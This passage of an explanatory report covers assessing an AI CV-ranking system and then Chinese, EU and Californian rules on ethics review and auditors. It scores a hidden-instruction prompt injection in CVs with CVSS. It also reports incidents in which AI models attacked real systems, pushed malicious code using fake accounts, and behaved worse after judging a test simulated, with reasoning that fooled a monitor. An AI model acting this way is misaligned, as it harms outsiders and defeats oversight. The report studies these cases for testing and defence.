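| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A short test without a successful attack is weak evidence that an AI system is secure. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a red team that makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success. It would need 299 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%.

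The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. If 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do, an attacker who repeats one wording 100 times still has only a 1% chance. An attacker who sees the result of each attempt can improve the next one, so the success rate may rise. The department's applicants see only an invitation or a rejection, weeks later, but an employer with the same software could test wordings on its own copy and sell the best one. The red team should therefore report the success rate and the number of attempts, both for each method and overall.

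How much a single successful attack matters depends on its effect. An attack that distorts one score may deny an honest applicant an interview, while one against a model with access to every CV and to email could expose all the applicants' data.

### Scoring a finding with CVSS

Security teams usually rate weaknesses with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. The newest version is 4.0, but many published scores still use version 3.1, which is easier to calculate by hand. An assessor might make these choices for the hidden instruction in a CV:

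| Metric | Choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, since the attacker uses a public website | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None, since anyone can apply | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None, since the system scores CVs automatically | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | 0 |
| Loss of integrity | Low, since the attacker changes one score | 0.22 |
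| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

If the effects stay within the ranking system, the calculation has two parts:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)] = 1.41

Their sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 5.3. CVSS calls scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium.

Another assessor could reasonably rate control over a score as a high loss of integrity, with a weight of 0.56, because the system exists to produce scores. The result would then be 7.5, or high. If only one attempt in a hundred works, a third assessor might choose high attack complexity and keep the low loss of integrity, which gives 3.7, or low. CVSS has no metric for a measured success rate, so assessors have to fit this uncertainty into a category designed for ordinary software.

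For comparison, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* mentions a score of 9.8 for a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. The formula gives that score when an equally easy attack causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

CVSS measures the technical severity of a weakness, not the risk to people, so the department still needs its ethical ratings.

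### Proposals for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks, often through other software, so a weakness in an agent can do more damage than the same weakness in a chatbot. OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for this. In version 0.5, a draft from 2025, an assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten features, including autonomy, memory, use of tools and unpredictability. The assessor averages the total with the CVSS score and multiplies the result by a factor for how far attackers have developed the exploit.

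Suppose this factor is 1 and the department keeps the CVSS 3.1 scores for simplicity, though the draft uses version 4.0. The ranking system gets 1 point for unpredictability and 0.5 for opacity. Its AIVSS score is (5.3 + 1.5)/2 = 3.4.

The department then considers an agent that can search all the CVs and email applicants. A hidden instruction could now cause a high loss of confidentiality, which raises the CVSS score to 8.2. With 6 points for its agent features, the agent has an AIVSS score of (8.2 + 6)/2 = 7.1.

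The draft separates the two systems more clearly than CVSS does, but it lowers both scores. If the department required every weakness scoring 4 or more to be fixed before launch, switching from CVSS to AIVSS would mean the hidden instruction no longer had to be fixed, even though the system had not changed. A formula in which agent features could only raise the CVSS score would avoid this problem. The draft may also count some features twice, since access to email affects both the CVSS score and the points for tools. Until such scores are more settled, the assessor should report the CVSS choices and the agent's permissions separately.

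### Fixing and retesting

The most dependable fixes limit what a successful attack can achieve. The vendor can stop the model from reading more than one CV at a time, accept only a number and a short explanation as output, and remove its access to email. A filter for hidden text also helps, but it doesn't stop an applicant from putting an instruction in visible text if they expect that nobody will read the CV.

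The red team then repeats the attacks that worked and tries new ones, because a fix may block only the wording that the testers reported. Suppose 12 of 300 attacks worked before the fix and none of 300 work afterwards. This is a real improvement, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, if 100 applicants each tried one attack, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

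The department should repeat its bias audit after a security fix. If the fix introduces a new converter, it might misread CVs with unusual layouts, which may be more common among applicants from some countries. The ETSI standard requires threat modelling whenever a setting changes, so the assessor should check that the vendor tells the department about changes to the system prompt as well as to the model.

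### When a test harms outsiders

Security tests can themselves cause harm. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but configuration errors had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

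The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had deliberately given its models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

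In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm, but concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its cyber tests.

The department's red team is unlikely to cause anything so dramatic, but it could easily send a real applicant a false rejection or expose a referee's phone number. The team should work on a separate copy of the system, with fictional applicants and no way to send email. Someone should confirm that the outside connections are closed before the first attack. The test plan should list the systems the team is allowed to attack, which none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did, and name a person who can stop the test.

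### Models that recognise a test

Isolation makes a test safer but less realistic, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In earlier work on whether models sabotage safety research, AISI found that all the models it tested could, when prompted, reliably distinguish its scenarios from data on real use. Neither of the two newest models spontaneously attempted sabotage. AISI considered this encouraging but could not rule out that the models would behave differently in real use.

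Recognising that a setting is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercises, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 test runs. In each of those harmful runs, the model's written reasoning described the setting, or at least the people in it, as fake. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, again only after describing the environment as simulated.

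These figures are hard to apply to real use. The models were right that the setting was fake, and the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. But Mythos 5 had given the same excuse on the real internet, despite considerable evidence that the setting was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of that incident and made the setting look more real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

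*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This seems right, because a security assessor cannot rely on a model to tell whether its setting is real.

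Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution.

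A model's reasoning can also mislead monitoring. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the repository incident, because the model's reasoning presented the setting as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the inputs, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. Assessors reviewing logs should therefore look at what the system did before reading its reasoning.

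The department can check how realistic its test is by mixing fictional CVs with real ones, used with the applicants' permission, and asking the model to tell them apart. If it can, it could have treated the fictional CVs differently during the test, although this does not prove that it did. The testers should then remove clues that a CV is fictional, such as employers that don't exist.

After launch, the department can add a few manipulated CVs to the ordinary uploads and remove them before recruiters make a shortlist. If none of 300 attacks worked in the laboratory but 3 of 100 work in live use, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model might have recognised the laboratory test, or the live converter might handle files differently. Either way, the department should stop relying on the laboratory result and have recruiters read the CVs without the scores until the vendor finds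 the cause.

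## Ethics committees and service centres in China

In China, an organisation's internal ethics committee, or a service centre acting on its behalf, decides whether a project may go ahead. Bias audits and security tests produce findings but do not settle that decision. The committees and centres work under the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued in spring 2026.

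The ministry released a draft on 22 August 2025, according to China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The ten bodies adopted the final text on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and announced it in early April. The Measures refine the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which covers research in every field. The older rules list risks to life and health, the environment, public order and sustainable development, and the Measures add human dignity. They therefore more clearly cover software that degrades job applicants without injuring anyone.

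Suppose a Chinese software company with 40 employees plans to build the department's ranking system. The Measures apply to research, technological development and "other activities" in China that may pose ethical risks, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The company's project is plainly development. It is less clear whether the Measures cover a department that buys the finished product, because they do not specify whether ordinary use counts as one of the "other activities". Article 27 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, places its duty on the deployer.

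### The application

The project leader applies to the company's own ethics committee, or to a service centre if the company has no suitable committee. According to Geopolitechs, every university, research institute and company that develops AI must set up a committee. However, the 2023 rule that the Measures refer to requires one only if an organisation's research involves ethically sensitive areas.

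The application has three parts. The first is a project plan that covers the funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended user groups. The second is an ethical risk assessment with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The ranking system's risk assessment might include the model's scores for pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break. The emergency plan might name the person who can switch off the scoring and explain how recruiters would finish a round without it. The ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), says reviewers should check that such plans are workable. But the company writes the risk assessment itself, and no article requires the committee to test the system, so a committee that wants a bias audit or a red team's report has to ask for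 one.

If documents are missing, the committee must list all of them at once, which protects the company from a series of new requests. It then chooses a procedure based on how likely and serious the risks are and whether there is an emergency.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | At least five committee members | 30 days, which the committee may extend |
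| Simplified | Everyday risks, minor changes to an approved plan, or follow-up of a project without major changes | At least two members | 30 days, which the committee may extend |
| Emergency | Urgent situations such as public emergencies | The committee or centre, under its own emergency rules | Usually 72 hours, or 36 hours for the first review if experts must also review the project |

Everyday risks are no greater than those people ordinarily meet in daily life. A careful committee would use the general procedure for the company's project, although the company could argue that the project poses only everyday risks because employers reject people every day. A fault in the ranking system could affect thousands of people at every employer that buys it, while one recruiter's mistake affects one shortlist.

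The simplified procedure has a good safeguard in that a project moves to the general procedure if either reviewer gives a negative opinion or has doubts, or if the reviewers disagree. The exception for minor changes needs more care. A company might describe replacing the underlying language model as a minor change because the website and scoring scale stay the same, even though the earlier test results no longer apply to the system.

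### The meeting and the six criteria

At least five members must attend a meeting under the general procedure. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and those attending must come from these different groups. The committee may invite outside experts with no direct interest in the project, but they cannot vote. The Measures do not specifically require a security expert, even though one of the six criteria concerns resistance to interference.

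| Criterion | What reviewers examine | A question about the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and the balance of risks and benefits | Do job applicants gain anything from faster shortlisting? |
| Fairness and justice | The choice of training data, and measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" | Did the company train the model on past decisions that favoured men? |
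| Controllability and trustworthiness | Whether the system copes with extreme situations and interference, and whether users can intervene | Can a hidden instruction raise a score, and can a recruiter overrule it? |
| Transparency and explainability | Whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks | Do applicants learn that software scores their CVs? |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs of data, algorithms and models at each stage, and the qualifications of staff | Can the company find out why a CV got a low score in March? |
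| Privacy protection | Safeguards when the company collects, stores, processes and uses data | When does the company delete old CVs? |

Because the criteria cover both ethics and security, the same committee has to handle the tension between transparency and security, but the Measures do not specify how.

### Decision, appeal and follow-up

The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, require changes or reject it. Geopolitechs' translation describes the option of requiring changes as approval after modification, but the ministry's explanation describes it as revision followed by another review. Under the translation, the company might be able to start work once it has made the changes, while under the ministry's explanation it would have to return to the committee first.

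When the committee requires changes or rejects a project, it must suggest modifications or give reasons. The company then has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee makes a new decision within seven working days. Three days is very little time to answer a technical objection, and the Measures provide no appeal to an independent body. People who would be subject to the system cannot appeal, though they can report violations through channels that authorities and organisations must set up.

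An approved project normally gets a follow-up review at least every 12 months. The project leader must also promptly report any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend or end the project. A department might run several recruitment rounds in a year, so these reports matter more than the annual review, but they depend on the company noticing a problem and being willing to disclose it.

If the company develops the system with a university, each may recognise the other's ethics review. This saves work but relies on the reviewing committee being competent. Liu Junrong, an institute director at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that ethics committees vary in ability and that recognising another committee's review does not mean skipping review. Liu was discussing medical research, and Chinese committees in that field presumably have more experience than those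 in software companies.

### Which projects need a second expert review

Three kinds of development need a second review:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

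The company's system is probably not on this list. An unfair rejection can cost someone years of income, but the third category covers only safety and health. The first category is harder to apply. Brain implants seem to fit, and a companion chatbot might too, depending on what counts as integrating a human and a machine. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) describes emotional dependence as an increasingly prominent risk, which is a reason to read the category broadly.

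A listed project must first pass the ordinary review. Companies owned by the central government, and institutions directly under central bodies, then apply to the relevant ministry, while others apply to the provincial authority. That ministry or authority organises a group of experts to examine whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. They have 30 days to reply, and the original committee makes the final decision based on their opinion. In most cases, follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

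Developers of recommendation algorithms, deepfake tools and generative AI services may already have to register with the authorities or get their approval. If that process includes ethical requirements, their projects may not need the second ethics review, which is done by experts. This exemption avoids duplicate work for a chatbot provider that has already tested its answers under the national safety standard. But it could also cover much of the second category, since many systems that influence public opinion are recommendation algorithms or chatbots. Exempt projects still need the first review. Geopolitechs describes proof of ethics review as a requirement for filing an algorithm, but none of the Measures' 37 articles imposes this.

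The Measures have no penalties of their own. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* notes that authorities would rely on other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The link to a penalty is fairly clear if the company leaks CVs, but less clear if it gives its committee a careless risk assessment and breaks no other rule.

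### Service centres

Provincial authorities or national ministries may establish a service centre, using an existing organisation as its base, but a company cannot open one on its own. The centre needs full-time staff who can carry out reviews, and it must register and file annual reports. A provincial authority or ministry supervises it.

Centres can offer ethics reviews, second reviews, training and advice. The company with 40 employees might pay a centre to review its ranking system instead of finding five suitable committee members. For a listed project, the authorities may also ask a centre to do the detailed work of the second review. This must be a different centre from the one that did the first review, so that no centre judges its own opinion.

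The ban does not cover advice. A centre could help the company write its risk assessment and then review it, and would have an obvious reason to find its own work adequate. The authorities could easily extend the ban to cover this.

MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported in August that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research arm of MIIT, was planning a centre that would both review AI projects and advise companies. CAICT meant to speed up preparations in the second half of the year. A centre close to the ministry would know the rules well, but it would be less independent of the government than a university's centre might be. For listed projects, the government also organises the second review.

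Software may take over part of the work. In July 2026 developers released a new version of "Yijian", an AI agent system for ethics review that now covers AI projects, mainly in medicine. *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (Fang, 2026) reports that Wang Guoyu, an ethicist on a national medical ethics committee, hopes the system will help countries in the global south. A service centre should compare the tool's assessments with those of its own reviewers before relying on it, because the wording of a text can mislead language models that judge it, and a company could learn to write applications that the tool rates favourably.

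### No weights and no limit on risk

The Measures specify what committees examine but not how to rate it. They contain no scale for likelihood or severity, no weights for the six criteria and no level of risk above which a committee must reject a project. Instead, reviewers must decide whether a balance is "reasonable" or a safeguard "sufficient".

Committees could reach different decisions about the same system and all comply with the Measures. If the ranking system did well on five criteria but had an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, one committee might approve it and ask for new figures in six months. Another might require changes before approving it, and a third might reject it because other employers would copy the result.

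This freedom is useful because a committee can refuse a system that completely excludes blind applicants, however well it performs otherwise. It can also consider a local problem that the drafters of a national formula did not foresee. But outsiders cannot judge how a committee uses its freedom without knowing its reasons, and the Measures do not require a committee to give reasons for an approval, or require any decision to be published.

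At the first annual meeting of China's new national society for science and technology ethics, in November 2026, the economist Jiang Xiaojuan said that ethical demands are hard to put into practice because there are principles but no concrete measures. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (Liu, 2026) also reports that the society plans to research guidelines and promote standards.

Guidance for particular fields can fill some of the gaps. In August 2026 a national committee published ethics guidance on AI research in medical imaging, with general requirements, special requirements and priorities for review. Liu (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, reports that researchers must check whether an algorithm's results hold up across different devices, hospitals and populations. A reviewer can ask for those results, which is easier than judging whether an algorithm is "trustworthy". Under the guidance, measures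 such as sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the algorithm detects, should also reach an appropriate standard, so somebody still has to decide what is appropriate. AI for hiring would need its own guidance, perhaps with tests on career breaks and screen readers.

### The 2026 pilot

MIIT ran a pilot of the new system from 1 June to 30 November 2026. It took place in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI. These regions nominated one or two cities each and had 11 days from the ministry's notice to submit their plans. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the main targets were:

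- more than five standards, on subjects such as ethics risk assessment and how to set up a committee
- at least three expert reviews of high-risk activities, which would help the authorities update the list
- a database of ethics risk cases

Cities were also to set up ethics committees and service centres, try out certifying organisations' ethics management, and direct organisations without a committee to a local centre. The ministry planned to monitor progress monthly.

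The case database could be the most useful of these. A committee that is unsure how seriously to treat the scoring of career breaks could look up what other committees decided and what happened afterwards. Each entry would have to include the facts, the ratings and the reasons. The database would also have to include rejected projects, because new reviewers would learn much less from approved projects alone.

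Three expert reviews are enough to find practical problems, such as missing documents or unrealistic deadlines, but far too few to show whether experts judge similar cases alike, since each of the three categories might have only one case. The pilot was also too short to test ordinary follow-up, because a project that a committee approved in June 2026 would not normally need its first follow-up until June 2027.

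No pilot city appears to have published results by early December. In August, vice-minister Xin Guobin said only that the ministry was organising reviews and services in several cities, as reported in Chengdu Shangbao's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). He also mentioned nearly 200 important AI standards, but that figure covers AI in general, so it does not show whether the pilot met its target. The cities' final reports will need careful reading, because cities that perform well can expect publicity, favourable policies and funding.

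### Help for companies and control by the state

Supporters of the Measures expect them to make ethics review affordable for small companies. In its explanation, MIIT mentions companies' lack of technical methods, standards and tools, and promises more help for small firms to reduce their costs. Lower costs are plausible for the company with 40 employees, which could hardly employ an ethicist and a lawyer for one project a year. The savings will depend on what centres charge and how quickly they work.

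Another argument is that clear limits encourage innovation. In a Southern Finance interview excerpted by China Daily, Zeng Tieyong, who directs a centre for mathematical AI, said that baseline rules can reduce risks while leaving industry enough room to innovate. Zeng also expects the pilot to produce methods that other regions can copy. However, the Measures do not yet set many clear limits. A company can find out which documents to submit but cannot predict whether its system will pass.

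The case for the pilot's early-warning network is stronger. If committees in three cities each find that the same language model scores older applicants lower, a shared warning could reach a fourth city before anyone uses the model there. Without the network, each committee would probably treat its finding as one company's problem.

Critics object to the political purposes the system can serve. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the opening of the 2025 draft, describes the reviews as a way to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The Measures do not use that phrase, but they list public order among the reasons for a review and require developers to follow the constitution, which makes the party's leadership a defining feature of China's political system.

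The list for second reviews supports the critics' concern. A company that developed an app to help tenants organise petitions could need a second review because the app can mobilise people. The local authority would organise the expert group, even if the tenants were complaining about that authority. The same category could cover software that runs thousands of fake accounts to manipulate voters or spread panic, which many people outside China would want reviewed, and the Measures do not distinguish it from the tenants' app.

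State supervision also limits who can challenge a decision. The government establishes and supervises the service centres, and CSET notes that even China's non-profit social organisations are at least quasi-official, because they must register and the party or a government body oversees them. This is less of a problem for the ranking system, where a provincial official may have no reason to defend unfair scores. It becomes serious when the government is the customer, as in the department's case, or when people the software affects want to criticise it.

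## Who may carry out an assessment

In China, only public authorities may establish an ethics service centre. In the EU, a member state examines an assessment body before it can start work. California will require many AI auditors to register from 2029 but won't test their skills, and Illinois lets an AI developer choose its own auditor. For many systems, the law requires no outside assessor, and in the EU these include the department's ranking system.

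### What providers in the EU may assess themselves

Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the EU market, it must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under "internal control", the provider does this itself by checking its own quality management system and technical documentation. Under the stricter procedure, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated for such work, examines both. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who must use which procedure:

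| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, border control, courts and most other high-risk uses that the Act lists | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, if the stricter procedure applies | The market surveillance authority, which acts as the notified body |
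| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires |

The department's vendor therefore assesses its own system, however many applicants the system ranks, and no authority checks beforehand whether the vendor's staff are competent. A company that sells software for picking out faces in a crowd needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the harmonised standards, or the specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. If neither exists, every such company needs one, so delays in writing standards increase the workload of notified bodies.

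There are good reasons for self-assessment, since the vendor knows its system better than an outside assessor would, and a small company may not be able to afford an outside assessment. But the vendor loses sales if its system fails the assessment. Providers also assess their own systems for courts and border control, so the line between self-assessment and outside assessment does not follow the severity of the harm.

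The Commission can move hiring and the other listed uses to the stricter procedure without a new law. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep self-assessment in place even where it works badly.

The 2026 amendments clarify that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. According to the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

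A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Replacing the language model inside the ranking system would probably count as one, and the vendor would again assess its own system. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count.

### How a body becomes a notified body

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its country. Under Article 31 of the Act, the organisation must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, and it may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its independence of judgement. It also needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data they use and the Act's requirements. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authority can later restrict,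 suspend or withdraw the designation.

The 2026 amendments added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes refer to the product or the biometric use, such as emotion recognition. Others refer to the technology, with separate codes for machine learning on structured data, audio, text, and images or video. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents come under "emerging" technologies. A body with expertise in medical scans might apply for the image code but not the text code.

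These codes help match assessors to technical problems, but they do not cover expertise in ethical risk. A body could have specialists in image processing and nobody who understands discrimination, unless the authority asks about discrimination when it checks the staff's knowledge of the Act. Hiring also has no code, because providers assess hiring systems themselves. If the Commission extended the stricter procedure to hiring, it would probably have to add a code and wait for bodies to apply for it.

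Many likely applicants are already notified bodies for medical devices or other products. They can use their existing certificates to support an application under the AI Act. Where the product law allows it, they can also make a single application under both laws. A body designated under several product laws has to apply under the AI Act only once.

The EU's AI Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. It is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale, but it must delegate the work to notified bodies. The provider pays the notified body directly. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the delegation at once, which is a faster sanction than withdrawing the body's designation.

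### The new EU dates and the notified bodies' warning

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which contains the 2026 amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the change mainly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment.

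Team-NB, an association of European notified bodies for medical devices, warned that the extra year for products would not be enough. It argued that almost two years had passed without much progress on designating notified bodies. Authorities could begin designating them only after the EU and national governments had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years for both the designations and the device assessments. Team-NB expected bottlenecks and "a failed implementation" for medical devices if policy did not change.

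If designation procedures opened in March 2027 and took a year, notified bodies would have only about five months to assess products before August 2028. The deadline for biometric systems is nine months after March 2027, so it would pass before designation was complete.

Team-NB's members have an interest in easier designation, but the EU also described a slow start when it explained the delay. In an earlier submission, Team-NB (2025) also complained that frequent changes and extensions to the rules leave companies unevenly prepared and make assessments more expensive. The postponement is another extension, and some companies will probably start later because of it.

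The final regulation lets existing product assessors, such as notified bodies for medical devices, assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act. Their national authority must first have checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31, and they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

The rules are less clear about a body that applies on time but is still waiting for an answer in February 2028. The article sets a deadline only for the application, but the explanatory text describes the power to assess as lasting 18 months from July 2026. On that reading, the power would end six months before the duties for products begin, just when manufacturers are likely to need assessors most. The Commission should settle this early. The temporary power covers only AI in regulated products, so it does not help providers of biometric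 systems.

### California's independent verification organisations

California adopted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for experts in AI risk, and AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register.

Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organisation is an AI auditor designated by California's Government Operations Agency. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models and in identifying suitable metrics and methods. Companies, universities and non-profits can all qualify.

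The agency must publish application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation by the same date. The first designations could therefore come well after that. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An organisation may accept a market-rate fee from a company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

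The law leaves the agency to decide how to recognise expertise, which is the most difficult question. Working groups will advise the agency, and must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers will later hire the organisations that meet the criteria, so the agency should publish their advice along with any objections.

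A practical test could give every applicant the same system with known faults. For the ranking software, the faults might be a penalty for career breaks, a converter that keeps hidden text, and an upload page that does not work with screen readers. An applicant that found only the hidden-text fault might be good at security testing but poor at judging ethical risk. SB 813 does not require such a test, but the agency could include one in its criteria.

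The agency must have procedures for acting on bad work, and these must consider misrepresentations in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and failure to follow appropriate standards. Each designated organisation must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify what it has removed.

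No company has to hire one of these organisations, and designation is not a state endorsement of the systems they assess. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case. Earlier versions of the bill gave developers more legal protection. One made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one let courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Without that protection, developers have less reason to pay for an assessment, but also less reason to look for a lenient assessor.

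In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one. The committee described independent verification organisations as "super-auditors" that would judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two levels. An organisation called Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it.

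### California's register of AI auditors

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The law covers less than its title suggests. Under the enacted definition, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model that are necessary for compliance with state law.

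If a Californian employer uses the ranking software and state law requires it to keep records of automated decisions, a consultant who audits the employer's record-keeping controls would have to register. A consultant who examines whether the software's written reasons demean applicants probably would not, unless a state law required controls on those reasons. A red team that attacks the model with manipulated CVs might also fall outside the definition, because it tests how the system behaves rather than the company's controls. An earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check on whether the system itself met safety, reliability and security requirements, but the final definition is closer to what accountants already do.

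People can continue to sell many ethical and security assessments without registering under AB 1405. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which supports third-party auditing, describes AB 1405 too broadly, as banning unregistered people from conducting an AI audit.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee, provides its contact details, describes its services, and lists the California laws it audits against and any certifications it holds. It also submits its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It can redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

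Auditors do not have to pass an exam or hold a minimum qualification. Each auditor must ensure that its team collectively has the necessary skills, and must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. The register will make it easier to find auditors and complain about them, but a registration number is little evidence of competence. Auditors must display that number in their advertising, which may make it look more like a licence than it is.

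Registered auditors must follow these independence rules:

- They cannot conduct an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count.
- They cannot audit a system, control or assessment that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- Their staff cannot seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
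- They cannot assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The ban on auditing one's own work covers assessments as well as software, so a consultant that wrote a vendor's risk assessment could not later audit it. The Chinese rules for ethics service centres leave this gap open. The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted rule, an auditor could apply for a job with the client within days of finishing a favourable report. The agency can adopt further professional standards, so it could add a waiting period.

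Audit reports must describe what the auditor did not assess and any gaps in the evidence or access. They must also suggest how to fix each problem where appropriate. The auditor signs the report and keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could still examine an audit long after the system has changed.

Licensed accountants must still register, but they count as meeting the law's requirements for reports, independence and the audit team's skills if their report covers the required subjects and they follow their profession's own rules, such as the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Those rules require professional competence in general terms, so a firm would need to judge carefully whether it has the AI expertise for a particular audit.

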